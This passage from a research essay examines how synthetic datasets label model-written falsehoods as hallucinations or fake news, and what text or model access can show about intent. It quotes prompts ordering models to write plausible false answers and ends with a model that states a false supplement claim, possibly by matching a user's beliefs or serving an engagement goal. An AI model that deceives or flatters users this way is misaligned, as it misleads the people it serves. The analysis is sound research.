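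Detectors that scored high within the dataset again scored lower on other data. The detector that did best on *BLUFF* had an average macro-F1 of 97.2% there but only 47.5% on 36,612 texts from 28 outside sources. The best result by any detector on those texts was 67.3%. The outside texts differed in many ways, including their subjects and how their publishers had labelled them, so the labelling rule may be only part of the reason.

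## How other synthetic datasets label falsehood, and what a label should record

Lucas and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to falsify news and called the results fake news. Other researchers have given models similar instructions and called the results hallucinations. Both are *ordered falsehoods*, meaning false text that a model writes because it was instructed to. The label seems to depend mostly on which kind of detector the researchers wanted to test.

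### Hallucinations made to order

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes genuine hallucinations as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. The errors in its test set, HaluCheck, were therefore inserted into correct text on purpose, which also means it is known exactly which words are wrong.

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 30,000 items from existing collections of questions, conversations and news summaries, and had ChatGPT write two wrong versions of each and choose the more plausible one. Their prompt for questions told ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It also included the right answer. In one worked example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is Highway 60, and the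 "hallucinated" answer is Highway 70. No person checked the results as part of this process, and the researchers concede that the samples still need quality control.

Some of these hallucinations are probably true. One of the three methods for summaries was to write something factual that the document does not support, and it produced 2,614 of the 10,000 summaries. In the researchers' example, a dog walker found a neglected chameleon in Marl Park. The "hallucinated" summary says that the park is in Cardiff, which the document does not mention. The "right" summary has the same fault, because it says that the chameleon was found in Cardiff Bay, which is not in the document either.

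Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT, used as a detector, failed to recognise 3,106 hallucinated summaries of this factual kind. They also report generating only 2,614 of them, so at least one of the counts must be wrong or refer to something else.

The HalluciGen task, a competition that Dürlich, Gogoulou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 Eloquent Lab*, had a generation step and a detection step. In the generation step, a model received a sentence and had to write one correct paraphrase or translation and one hallucinated one. For translation, the organisers' baseline asked Llama 2 for an incorrect translation. They had tried the word "hallucination" in the prompt without success, and they could not get specialised translation models to translate badly.

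An entailment model then checked the output and counted a hallucinated version as successful if it did not follow from the source. Bui, Brech and colleagues entered several models, which they describe in *The Two Sides of the Coin* (2024). Of the deliberately wrong English paraphrases their Llama 3 system wrote, 98% were successful.

The detection step used a separate set of sentence pairs, and most of their errors were not made by asking a model to produce them. For paraphrases, annotators kept a model's own error if there was one and otherwise wrote one by hand. The translation errors came mainly from an existing test set. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination in all of these pairs as anything the source does not entail. If the source says "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and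 windy" is a hallucination but "it is cold" is not. Annotators applied this definition consistently, with an agreement score of 0.90 for English, where 1 is perfect.

Each error in the dataset has one of eleven types, such as "number", "negation" or "natural". Annotators used "natural" only for errors that a model made unprompted and that fitted no other type. A wrong number is labelled "number" whether a model produced it or an annotator invented it, so users cannot fully separate the models' own errors from the annotators' invented ones.

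### Hallucinations that nobody ordered

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. They therefore gave six models 2,965 ordinary tasks and collected 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three passages, described restaurants and bars from Yelp data, and summarised news. The prompts for the first two tasks included an instruction to use only the supplied material, and the Yelp prompt also included "Don't make up information".

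Annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of the responses, ranging from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B. For example, one source text mentioned a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and a model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a third reviewed any large disagreements. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated.

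RAGTruth also has a label, "implicit_true", for unsupported details that may be true, such as the name of a local officer. It applies to 13.5% of the 14,289 marked passages. Users of the dataset can therefore decide whether to count these details as hallucinations.

Other datasets of errors that models made without being asked to are smaller or were cheaper to produce. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the shared task SHROOM, for which five annotators labelled each of 4,000 outputs from translation, paraphrasing and definition-writing systems. *LUMINA* (2025) describes HalluRAG, for which GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences and labelled three other models' answers. People then verified the labels.

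HaluEval also has an unprompted part. Li and colleagues took general queries, had ChatGPT answer each one three times, and kept the 5,000 queries on which its answers differed most. Three people judged each response, and the majority found a hallucination in 977 of them, or 19.5%. Because the researchers selected queries likely to produce hallucinations, this rate is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT hallucinated in general. *HalluLens* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a successor, HaluEval 2.0, whose 8,770 questions emphasise edge cases.

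Belikova and Rykov (2026) call such sets "semi-natural" in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors. The model makes the errors itself, but under conditions that someone has arranged to make them likely. In PsiloQA, for example, the builders withheld the passage a model needed to answer the question. Belikova and Rykov reserve "natural" for errors that arise in the intended task, and "synthetic" for errors that someone creates directly.

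### Fake news made to order

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, built a fake-news dataset with two model families, GLM and Llama. It contains 129,085 "fake" and 41,706 "legitimate" texts, all based on human-written news from FakeNewsNet, one of F3's sources. The legitimate texts are polished articles and combined summaries. The fakes come from four kinds of instruction:

- Change an article's tone "without changing the content and meaning". A fake story becomes neutral, or a true one becomes sensational.
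- Alter the events, statements, actions and numbers in a true article.
- Merge a fake article and a true one.
- Write a news article from a given message.

Only the second instruction clearly requires new falsehoods. A true story told in a sensational tone may contain nothing false, but it still goes into the dataset as "fake". F3's filter would probably have removed it because it was accurate.

The researchers consider it crucial to separate "intentional, prompt-guided machine deception" from "unintentional LLM hallucination". To measure hallucination, they applied PURIFY, the F3 filter, to the legitimate texts, the changes of tone and the merged articles, and reported that 9.23% departed from their sources. This is a sensible use of the filter, because the instructions for these texts did not ask the model to invent anything. But they left out the articles written from a message, where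 the model has to supply the most content and is perhaps most likely to invent. Annotators also reviewed 1,708 texts, but they assessed qualities such as fluency and toxicity, so their review provides little evidence about whether the texts are true.

### One act, two labels

| Dataset | Size | Who or what wrote the errors | Instruction | Label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, ordered part | 30,000 items | ChatGPT | Write a plausible but incorrect version | Hallucinated | ChatGPT chose the more plausible of two versions |
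| HaluEval, query part | 5,000 responses | ChatGPT | Answer the query | Hallucination, yes or no | Three people, by majority |
| HalluciGen, generation | One pair per source sentence | Competing models | Write a correct and a hallucinated version | Hallucination | An entailment model |
| HalluciGen, detection | 638 test pairs | People, programs and models | Varied | Hallucination, in eleven types | Annotators, for paraphrases |
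| SHROOM | 4,000 outputs | Task-specific systems | Translate, paraphrase or define | Hallucination | Five people |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses | Six models | Answer, describe or summarise | Hallucination, in four types | Two people, sometimes three |
| MegaFake | 170,791 texts | GLM and Llama | Change tone, alter facts, merge articles or write from a message | Fake | PURIFY for some types, and people for quality |

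The requested errors in HaluEval and the altered articles in MegaFake are both made by giving a model something true and asking for a plausible false version. If a model changed "Highway 60" to "Highway 70" in a news story, the result could go into either dataset, labeled a hallucination in HaluEval and intentional deception in MegaFake. The same is true of HalluciGen's generation step and F3. In both, a requested error must also fail an entailment test.

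Neither label fits well. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors because the researchers asked it to, so they are not faults in the sense that RAGTruth's errors are. Under Wang, Ng and colleagues' own distinction, HaluEval's errors belong with prompt-guided deception. MegaFake's altered articles, like F3's fakes, are not disinformation under the usual definition.

The labels can even be reversed. MegaFake has 45,152 articles that a model wrote from a message, without any instruction to add falsehoods. If the message was true and the model invented a detail, that detail is more like an ordinary hallucination than any of the falsehoods in HaluEval that a model was told to write.

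### Do ordered errors resemble spontaneous ones?

Errors a model writes on instruction may be poor substitutes for spontaneous ones, and if so, the choice of label matters more. When ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors, it was given the right answer, and its wrong answer could be only about five words longer. A model that hallucinates usually has no answer key and no such length limit.

The errors also take different forms. In HaluEval's conversations, 8,330 of the 10,000 errors that a model was told to write come from a method that replaces one entity with a very similar one, such as Christopher Nolan with Steven Spielberg. In RAGTruth, models added unsupported information much more often than they contradicted their sources. The tasks differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a detector trained to find swapped names would probably miss added details such as invented happy hour times.

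The gap between synthetic and real errors may be wider in translation. An early method damaged a good sentence and had a language model repair it, which produced fluent text with the wrong meaning. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that synthetic errors like these differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations. Real hallucinations include output partly or wholly detached from the source.

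HaluEval contains both hallucinations written to order and hallucinations that arose unprompted, but its scores don't show which kind is easier to detect, because the two tests have different baselines. ChatGPT was right about 58.53% to 72.40% of the ordered samples, depending on the task. Each sample was the right or wrong version, picked at random, so guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT was right about 79.44% of the unprompted responses, but 80.5% of them contained no hallucination, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored slightly higher.

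*HalluGen* (2025) is one of two studies that tested detectors on real errors after training them only on artificial ones. It used images, so the comparison is loose. It trained a detector on 4,350 restored images, including ones with artificial faults, and measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random faulty image above a random sound one (0.5 is chance). The detector scored 0.91 on new artificial faults that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 on new ones that only added to it, and 0.73 on real output from restoration programs.

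The more relevant study is *HalluPeer* (2026), on hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers had the model Qwen3-32B insert errors into reviews and trained detectors on the results. When other models inserted the errors, the detectors' scores for the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not merely learned patterns specific to Qwen's errors. The researchers also collected 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators identified 20 hallucinations, and the best detector found all 20.

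The detector also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to the other 1,141 reviews, the detector raised about 252 false alarms, and only about one in fourteen of its warnings was correct. Because there were only 20 cases, its true success rate could be as low as about 83%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. *HalluPeer* shows that a detector can learn to find real errors from artificial ones, if its users can tolerate many false alarms. Guerreiro and colleagues' objection concerns translations that are detached from their source, which are very different from an otherwise sound review with an error inserted. How well detectors transfer probably depends on whether the artificial errors include the forms that real ones take.

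It may also depend on variety. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a detector soon detects a fixed generator's errors easily and stops improving. The paper's solution is to let the generator evolve along with the detector.

In a cleaner experiment, one model would use the same documents to write both errors it was told to make and errors it made without being told to. Researchers could then train a detector on each kind and test both detectors on both kinds. At a minimum, they could train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, such as RAGTruth, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) advises. Either approach requires knowing which errors the model was told to make, and a label such as "hallucination" does not record that.

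### Seven fields instead of one label

A dataset could keep a short record for each text. *HALO* (2023) offers a precedent, a standard vocabulary that covers six types of hallucination and the details of the experiment that produced them. The confusions above suggest seven fields for this record.

**Source text.** The record should include the exact text the model was given, or note that there was none. Without that text, nobody could discover that both chameleon summaries mention a city that isn't in the document.

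**Instruction.** The full prompt separates ordered errors from spontaneous ones. It also shows when a model was only asked to change the tone.

**Truth of each claim.** Each claim is true, false or unknown, relative to a stated reference world, as Liu and colleagues propose.

**Support in the source.** A label should record whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. Recording this separately from truth identifies claims that are true but missing from the source, which RAGTruth marks as "implicit_true".

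The **omissions and framing** field records facts a reader would need that the text leaves out, and any slant in its wording. Datasets rarely cover this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks in *From Hallucination to Scheming* and found that all of them test for invented content, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

One easy way to gather evidence of what a generator represented as true is to ask it the question again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly when someone rewords the question, changes the instructions or adjusts the settings. If the model is always wrong and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation". These labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. A correct answer on another attempt shows that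 the model could produce the right answer, but not that it represented its first answer as false.

**Intended use** is what the person who requested the text meant to do with it. If a later user has a different purpose, that purpose needs its own entry.

### Four texts with their records

The four invented texts below are based on this item, in which both sentences are true: "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 9,000 passengers in May. Fog cancelled it on two days."

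| Field | A slip | An ordered error | A true addition | A loaded rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 19,000 passengers in May." | "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 19,000 passengers in May." | "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 9,000 passengers in May, more than in April." | "Not once but twice, fog wiped out the Harrow Bay ferry in May!" |
| Source text | The item | The item | The item | The item |
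| Instruction | Summarise accurately | Summarise with one wrong number | Summarise accurately | Make it sensational without changing the facts |
| Truth, by the ferry's records | False | False | Both claims true | True |
| Support in the source | Contradicted | Contradicted | First claim supported, second neither supported nor contradicted | Supported |
| Omissions and framing | Omits the fog | Omits the fog | Omits the fog | Omits the 9,000 passengers, alarming tone |
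| Evidence of what the generator represented as true | Gave 9,000 in eight of ten further attempts | The prompt contained the right number and asked for a wrong one | None collected | Nothing in the text is false |
| Intended use | Council newsletter | Testing a detector | Council newsletter | Campaign leaflet, to make the ferry look unreliable |

The slip and the requested error are the same sentence, and their records differ only in the instruction, the evidence about the generator and the intended use. If the researcher had requested the error for a fake-news dataset, only the intended use in its record would change, to name a different kind of detector.

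With a single-word label, much of this disappears:

| Label | Which of the four could receive it | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" | The slip, the ordered error and the true addition | The instruction, whether the text is true, what the generator represented as true, and the intended use |
| "Fake" | The ordered error and the loaded rewrite | Whether the text is true, whether the source supports it, and the intended use |
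| "Disinformation" | The loaded rewrite, on accounts that allow true content | Whether the text is true, whether the source supports it, and what the model was asked to do |
| "Faithful" | The loaded rewrite | The instruction, the framing and the intended use |

"Faithful" and "disinformation" can both be correct labels for the loaded rewrite. A detector trained on two datasets that each used one of these labels would receive contradictory labels for the same text.

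### What the record would cost

One objection to recording seven fields is the cost. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour, and two people read each of the 17,790 responses. If each reading took three minutes, the readings would cost about $44,000, not counting any third reviews. That would cover only the support field and part of the truth field. Judging omissions would take longer, and the re-asking test requires about ten more responses per item and a known right answer.

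However, three of the fields are easy to record when someone generates the text, because that person already has the source text and the instruction, and knows the intended use. Saving them takes a few lines of code and some storage.

For ordered errors, recording part of the information about truth and support also takes little extra work. HaluCheck's builders know which words they changed, and the models that wrote *BLUFF*'s fakes logged their changes. Someone still has to check that the original was true and that the model followed its instructions, which GPT-3.5 did not always do for F3. Builders could fill in the fields that take the most work for a random sample and leave them blank for most texts. A blank field misleads readers less than a label that only seems to answer the question.

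The instruction and the intended use take no extra work to record when the text is generated, but they are the hardest fields to recover later. An annotator can check the ferry's passenger numbers years afterwards, but cannot tell from the sentence "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 19,000 passengers in May" whether anyone asked for a false figure. Recording these fields works for datasets and for organisations that log their own models' output, but a propagandist has no reason to keep an honest record. For text of unknown origin, an annotator has to infer the instruction and the intended use from other evidence.

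## What can be told from the text alone

A test that uses only the sentence "The Harrow Bay ferry carried 19,000 passengers in May" can't show whether the model made a mistake or was told to give a false figure. Similarly, if two models write the same statement and only one is lying, the text alone can't show which.

Text can be evidence of intent if deliberate falsehoods usually differ from accidental ones, for example in wording or in whom the errors favour. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. In most experiments, people or classifiers judge whether a text is false or whether a machine wrote it.

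### What each tool measures

| Tool | What it compares the text with | What it measures | Result for the ferry sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Records and other outside evidence | Truth | False |
| Entailment model | The source | Support in the source | Contradicted |
| Machine-text detector | Patterns in human and machine writing | Who or what wrote it | Machine-written, if the detector works |
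| Fake-news classifier | Patterns in texts already labelled "real" or "fake" | Resemblance to one group or the other | Depends on its training examples |

None of these tools measures intent. A fake-news classifier can only learn whatever separated the two groups in its training data, though the word "fake" may suggest that it detects dishonesty.

Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction by a hallucination detector scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

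### Chen and Shu's three kinds of generation

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) divide false machine-written text into three kinds by how a user might obtain it. In hallucinated generation, an ordinary user asks for news and gets invented details. In arbitrary generation, a user asks for misinformation without supplying any material. In controllable generation, the user supplies a text for the model to reword, expand or falsify. Chen and Shu class the first kind as unintentional and the other two as intentional.

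Their dataset, LLMFake, contains all three kinds. ChatGPT wrote 100 hallucinated items and 300 arbitrary ones. ChatGPT and six open models paraphrased, rewrote and expanded 587 false items people had written about politics, celebrities and COVID-19. ChatGPT also falsified true political articles in six ways, such as leaving facts out or using outdated information.

Ten people recruited online read samples of ChatGPT's items and of human-written fake news, and marked each as "factual" or "nonfactual" from their own impression. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same task without training examples. The table gives the percentage of false items that the people and each model identified. The figures for human-written news and the controllable kinds come from the political items. A dash marks a rate that the paper gives only in a chart.

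| Kind of text | What the prompt asked for | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written fake news | No prompt | 40.7 | 15.7 | 48.6 |
| Hallucinated | A piece of news | 9.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Totally arbitrary | A piece of misinformation | 21.8 | – | – |
| Partially arbitrary | Misinformation of a given type or on a given subject | 33.2 | – | – |
| Controllable: paraphrase | A paraphrase of a false article | 38.4 | 10.2 | 41.7 |
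| Controllable: rewriting | A more convincing version, in a calm and serious style | 24.2 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| Controllable: open-ended | A news story based on a false sentence | 21.4 | 7.2 | 22.0 |
| Controllable: manipulation | A falsified version of a true article | 34.3 | – | – |

People and both models were worst at detecting the hallucinated news, the only kind for which nobody had requested or supplied a falsehood. Chen and Shu explain that its errors are often in small details such as dates, names and numbers, which look no different from correct ones. But the comparison is only rough, because the topics differed and a prompt that asks for "misinformation" may encourage wilder claims than one that asks for news.

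The rewritten articles allow a better comparison because they keep the content of the human-written ones. People identified 40.7% of the human-written articles as false but only 24.2% of the rewritten ones, so a calm style seems to make the same falsehood more believable. Paraphrasing alone did not significantly change people's results.

LLMFake contains no true items, so these rates do not show how well readers could tell true from false. Someone who marked everything "nonfactual" would score 100%. One of the ten readers had the highest or second-highest rate for every kind of text, which may reflect unusual perceptiveness or just a greater tendency to mark text "nonfactual".

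GPT-4's detection rate also varied by subject. It identified about half of the human-written political and COVID-19 falsehoods but only 3.8% of the false celebrity stories. When told to reason step by step, it identified 62.6% of the political falsehoods, 81.0% of the COVID-19 ones and 26.3% of the celebrity ones.

Chen and Shu's distinction between intentional and unintentional text depends on the intent they imagine a user having, not on anything in the text. Their paraphrasing prompt only asks the model to paraphrase a passage and keep the content the same. Someone who believed a false passage could send the same prompt in good faith and get the same output.

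### Style can identify a machine, but not a falsehood

Studies of human liars have found that people's wording changes when they lie. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is also true of language models. Stylometry is the analysis of measurable features of writing style, and researchers have long used it to identify a text's author.

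The researchers gave CNN articles and questions about them to Grover, a model trained on news. They labelled its answers true or false by hand and discarded the nonsensical ones. They then trained a classifier, also based on Grover, to separate true answers from false ones. In a second test, they inverted statements in *New York Times* articles by adding and removing words such as "not". For comparison, they trained the classifier to separate machine-written from human-written text.

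| What the classifier had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Machine-written and human-written articles | 94% |
| Human-written articles with and without one machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Machine-written and human-written answers | 83% |
| True and false machine-written answers | 71% |
| True and false machine-written answers, when the false ones were short | 62% |
| Original articles and copies with two changed negations | 53% |

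The classifier could detect a single machine-written sentence in a long article but often could not tell whether such a sentence was true. Even the 71% may overstate how well it could judge truth. The researchers labelled an answer false if it contained at least one false statement, so longer answers were more likely to be labelled false, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%.

The researchers imagined a responsible user who would keep only Grover's true answers and a malicious user who would keep only its false ones. Nobody had asked Grover for false answers, so these were ordinary hallucinations that became disinformation, in the simulation, when someone chose to use them. Choosing an answer does not change its wording, so no analysis of style could have detected the malicious user's intent.

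Looking things up helped in judging whether the answers were true. A volunteer who judged the answers from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, while another who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Detectors that treat machine writing as fake

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on real and fake news written by people and on fake news written by ChatGPT, so all the machine-written news in the training data was false. On celebrity news, the RoBERTa-Large detector caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes and 78.0% of the human-written ones.

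The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real news. RoBERTa-Large classified only 24.2% of these paraphrases as real, compared with 80.9% of human-written real articles. The other nine detectors classified between 31% and 58% of the paraphrases as real. The detectors had apparently been treating machine style as a sign that an article was fake. When the researchers added such paraphrases to the training data, all ten detectors classified at least 89% of them as real and also caught more human-written fakes.

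This helps to explain why Su and colleagues' detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes while Chen and Shu's caught few. Chen and Shu used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had to judge whether each story was plausible. Su and colleagues' trained detectors could classify a machine-written fake correctly just by recognising that a machine had written it.

Newer detectors still have this problem. *Lost in Speech* tested two, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, trained on data in which people wrote all the real news and models wrote all the fake news. The table shows how often each labelled Russian-language news as fake.

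| News item | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, faithfully rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, human-written | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, model-written | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT labelled nearly all machine-written news as fake, whether or not it was true, so it was useless for judging such text. mDeBERTa could still partly separate true from false, but it labelled more than half of the accurate rewrites as fake. Both did better on human-written news, but the false items came from a fact-checking site and the true ones from news outlets, so the detectors may have relied on differences other than truth.

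A detector could therefore label a newspaper's accurate stories as fake if the newspaper used a model to tidy them up. In F3, the same model wrote both the real and the fake news, which removes this shortcut, but the trained detectors still scored much lower on later news than on earlier news.

Changing the style can also hide a falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 scores of leading detectors fell by as much as 38%.

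### Does an order to lie leave a trace?

An instruction to write fake news might affect a text's wording even when the result reads naturally. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, looked for such a trace with a detector called LIFE. They gave an article to a language model along with an instruction to write fake news, and recorded how probable the model found each word or part of a word, given what came before it. If the article has *N* of these units and *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability of unit *i*, its average score is:

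−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ)

A low score means the article's wording was predictable to the model. Machine-written fake news tended to score lower than machine-written real news, but the scores overlapped. To make the difference clearer, LIFE selects the ten sentences that most affect an ordinary classifier's output and passes their word probabilities to a second classifier.

LIFE was 90.0% accurate on political news and 93.7% on celebrity news, compared with 82.4% and 87.5% for BERT, an ordinary text classifier. Both were much more accurate than Schuster and colleagues' classifier, which scored 71% on true and false answers.

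The results are compatible because the texts were generated in different ways. Grover generated its true and false answers from the same kind of prompt. The political and celebrity news came from Su and colleagues' datasets, where ChatGPT generated the fake articles from a headline and a short description and the real ones by paraphrasing existing articles. A detector could therefore learn to distinguish invented text from paraphrased text. An invented story may well be easier for a language model to predict than a paraphrase that keeps a reporter's names and figures.

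Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the instruction matters. Removing it from the model that calculates the probabilities made LIFE less accurate on all four datasets they tried. But they did not test LIFE on spontaneous errors, so it might respond to any invented detail, whether or not someone had asked for it. Even if LIFE could reliably detect the instruction, it would not show why someone gave it.

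*HALLMARK* (2026) comes closer to comparing requested and spontaneous falsehoods. It compares the title length, number of authors and year of artificial false citations with those of citations that models hallucinated, across nine categories. Six categories showed no significant difference. In the other three, the main difference was that the artificial citations had more authors, typically three or four instead of two or three.

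This is weak evidence that ordered and spontaneous errors are alike. The comparison had only about 5 to 20 real examples in each category, so it could reveal only large differences, and it did not cover meaning. *HalluPeer* offers indirect support, since a detector trained on ordered errors also found 20 real ones. But if the two kinds do look alike, they will be hard to tell apart from the text. The taxonomy by Shi and colleagues lists fabricated citations under both goal-directed deception and deception without a goal.

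### What readers notice and share

Readers notice some machine-written falsehoods. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the US answers from GPT-3.5 to general-knowledge questions. Each person saw six accurate answers, six with minor "hallucinations" and six with major ones. In one example, the minor version changed the colour white in the accurate answer to a "pale violet hue", and the major version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

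The researchers had prompted GPT-3.5 to write these falsehoods as part of a game, so the results may not apply to errors that models make without being asked to.

People rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and could like, dislike or share it. The researchers counted a false answer as detected if its rating was 1 or 2, so someone choosing ratings at random would detect 40% of false answers.

| | Accurate | Minor falsehood | Major falsehood |
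|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
| Correctly judged | 72.3% | 28.6% | 52.9% |
| Liked | 71.1% | 52.1% | 34.2% |
| Disliked | 10.4% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| Shared | 15.1% | 12.3% | 11.4% |

The average ratings show that people could distinguish the three kinds of answer to some extent, even though they detected fewer minor falsehoods than random ratings would have. A warning that answers might be inaccurate, shown to half of the participants, raised detection from 25.3% to 31.8% for minor falsehoods and from 48.4% to 57.4% for major ones, without significantly lowering trust in accurate answers. But the warning did not significantly change how often people liked or shared answers.

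According to Nahar and colleagues, a hallucination becomes disinformation when someone generates or spreads it intending to cause harm. Sharing alone does not show that intention, because the person may believe the hallucination, find it funny or want to warn others about it. Nahar and colleagues note earlier findings that people share content for reasons unrelated to whether they think it is accurate.

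Readers seem to be worse than trained classifiers at recognising machine writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate whether news fragments were written by a person or a machine and, on a separate scale, whether they were legitimate or fake. Average authorship ratings did not differ significantly between human-written and machine-written fragments.

The separate scales are an improvement because a "real or fake" question can confuse authorship with truth. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison depends on very few human-written ones. The reported numbers also conflict, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318. Neither scale covered whether anyone had meant to mislead.

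### How much one cue can show

If researchers found a cue, such as angry wording, that was more common in deliberate falsehoods, how much it proved would still depend on how common deliberate falsehoods were. Suppose 100 of 1,000 false texts are deliberate, and the cue appears in 40% of those and 20% of the others. The cue would then appear in 40 deliberate texts and 180 others, so about 18% of the texts containing it would be deliberate.

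| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not deliberate | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 texts with the cue, 40 are deliberate, so the probability that such a text is deliberate is:

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

The cue is twice as common in deliberate falsehoods as in other falsehoods, but its presence raises the probability that a falsehood is deliberate only from 10% to 18%. Its absence lowers that probability to about 8%.

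If half of all false texts were deliberate, a cue twice as common in deliberate falsehoods as in other false texts would raise the probability that a false text was deliberate from 50% to 67%. If only 1% were deliberate, the same cue would raise it to 2%. The starting figure has to come from outside the text, for example from what is known about the website that published it. The figure can't come from a dataset, because the people who build it decide how many deliberate falsehoods to include.

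Several cues together could be stronger evidence than one. Four cues of this strength would raise the probability from 10% to 64% if they were independent, but cues in the same text rarely are. A writer who uses angry adjectives probably also uses exclamation marks, so counting both as independent cues would exaggerate the evidence.

### When every error favours the same side

A collection of texts can reveal a pattern that no single text can. Suppose an online news digest makes ten errors about the plan to close Harrow Bay's library, and all ten favour the council. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to favour either side, the probability that all ten favour the same side is:

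2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 2/1,024 ≈ 0.002

The factor of two accounts for the fact that ten errors against the council would have been just as striking. The evidence weakens quickly if some of the errors favour the other side. The probability that at least nine of the ten favour the same side is about 0.02, and the probability that at least eight do is about 0.11.

The calculation is valid only if the investigator collects every error, not just the suspicious ones, and decides what counts as favouring each side before counting. Ten repetitions of one mistake count as one error. Checking many texts also produces false alarms. If someone checked 50 digests with ten errors each, and every error was equally likely to favour either side, there would be about a 9% chance that all the errors in at least one digest favoured the same side.

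A result of 0.002, even if valid, shows only that symmetric errors would rarely produce such a pattern. It is not the probability that the errors were accidental, because errors can be lopsided without anyone intending it. For example, the digest may rely on the council's press releases, or its model may have learned from text that mostly favored the council.

Suppose there are 100 digests like this one. In 60 of them, each error is as likely to favour the council as to go against it. Another 30 innocently rely on a slanted source, and the owners of the remaining 10 slant the news on purpose. In both slanted groups, each error has a 95% chance of favouring the council.

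| Cause of the errors | Digests | Expected number with all ten errors favouring the council |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric mistakes | 60 | 0.06 |
| Slanted source | 30 | 18 |
| Deliberate slant | 10 | 6 |

If all ten errors in a text favor the same side, they almost rule out mistakes that are equally likely to favor either side, but the probability of a deliberate slant rises only from 10% to 25%. More errors of the same kind would hardly help, because a slanted source and a dishonest owner would produce the same pattern.

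Comparing the digest with its sources would help more. If the press releases contain the same errors, the digest probably copied them, and any intent to mislead would lie with whoever wrote the press releases or chose to rely on them. If the sources are correct, the slant was introduced when the digest was written, but it was not necessarily deliberate. The silent reversals in Zahraei and colleagues' experiments also favoured one side, although the researchers had asked only for summaries.

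## What can be told with access to the model

An investigator who knows which model wrote a text and can still use that model can test explanations that the text alone leaves open. Some tests only involve asking the model more questions. Others require access to the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or to a record of its internal activity as it writes.

### One false sentence, three explanations

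Shi and colleagues imagine a model generating a false claim for a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The claim could have several causes. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but match its answer to what the user seems to believe, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged.

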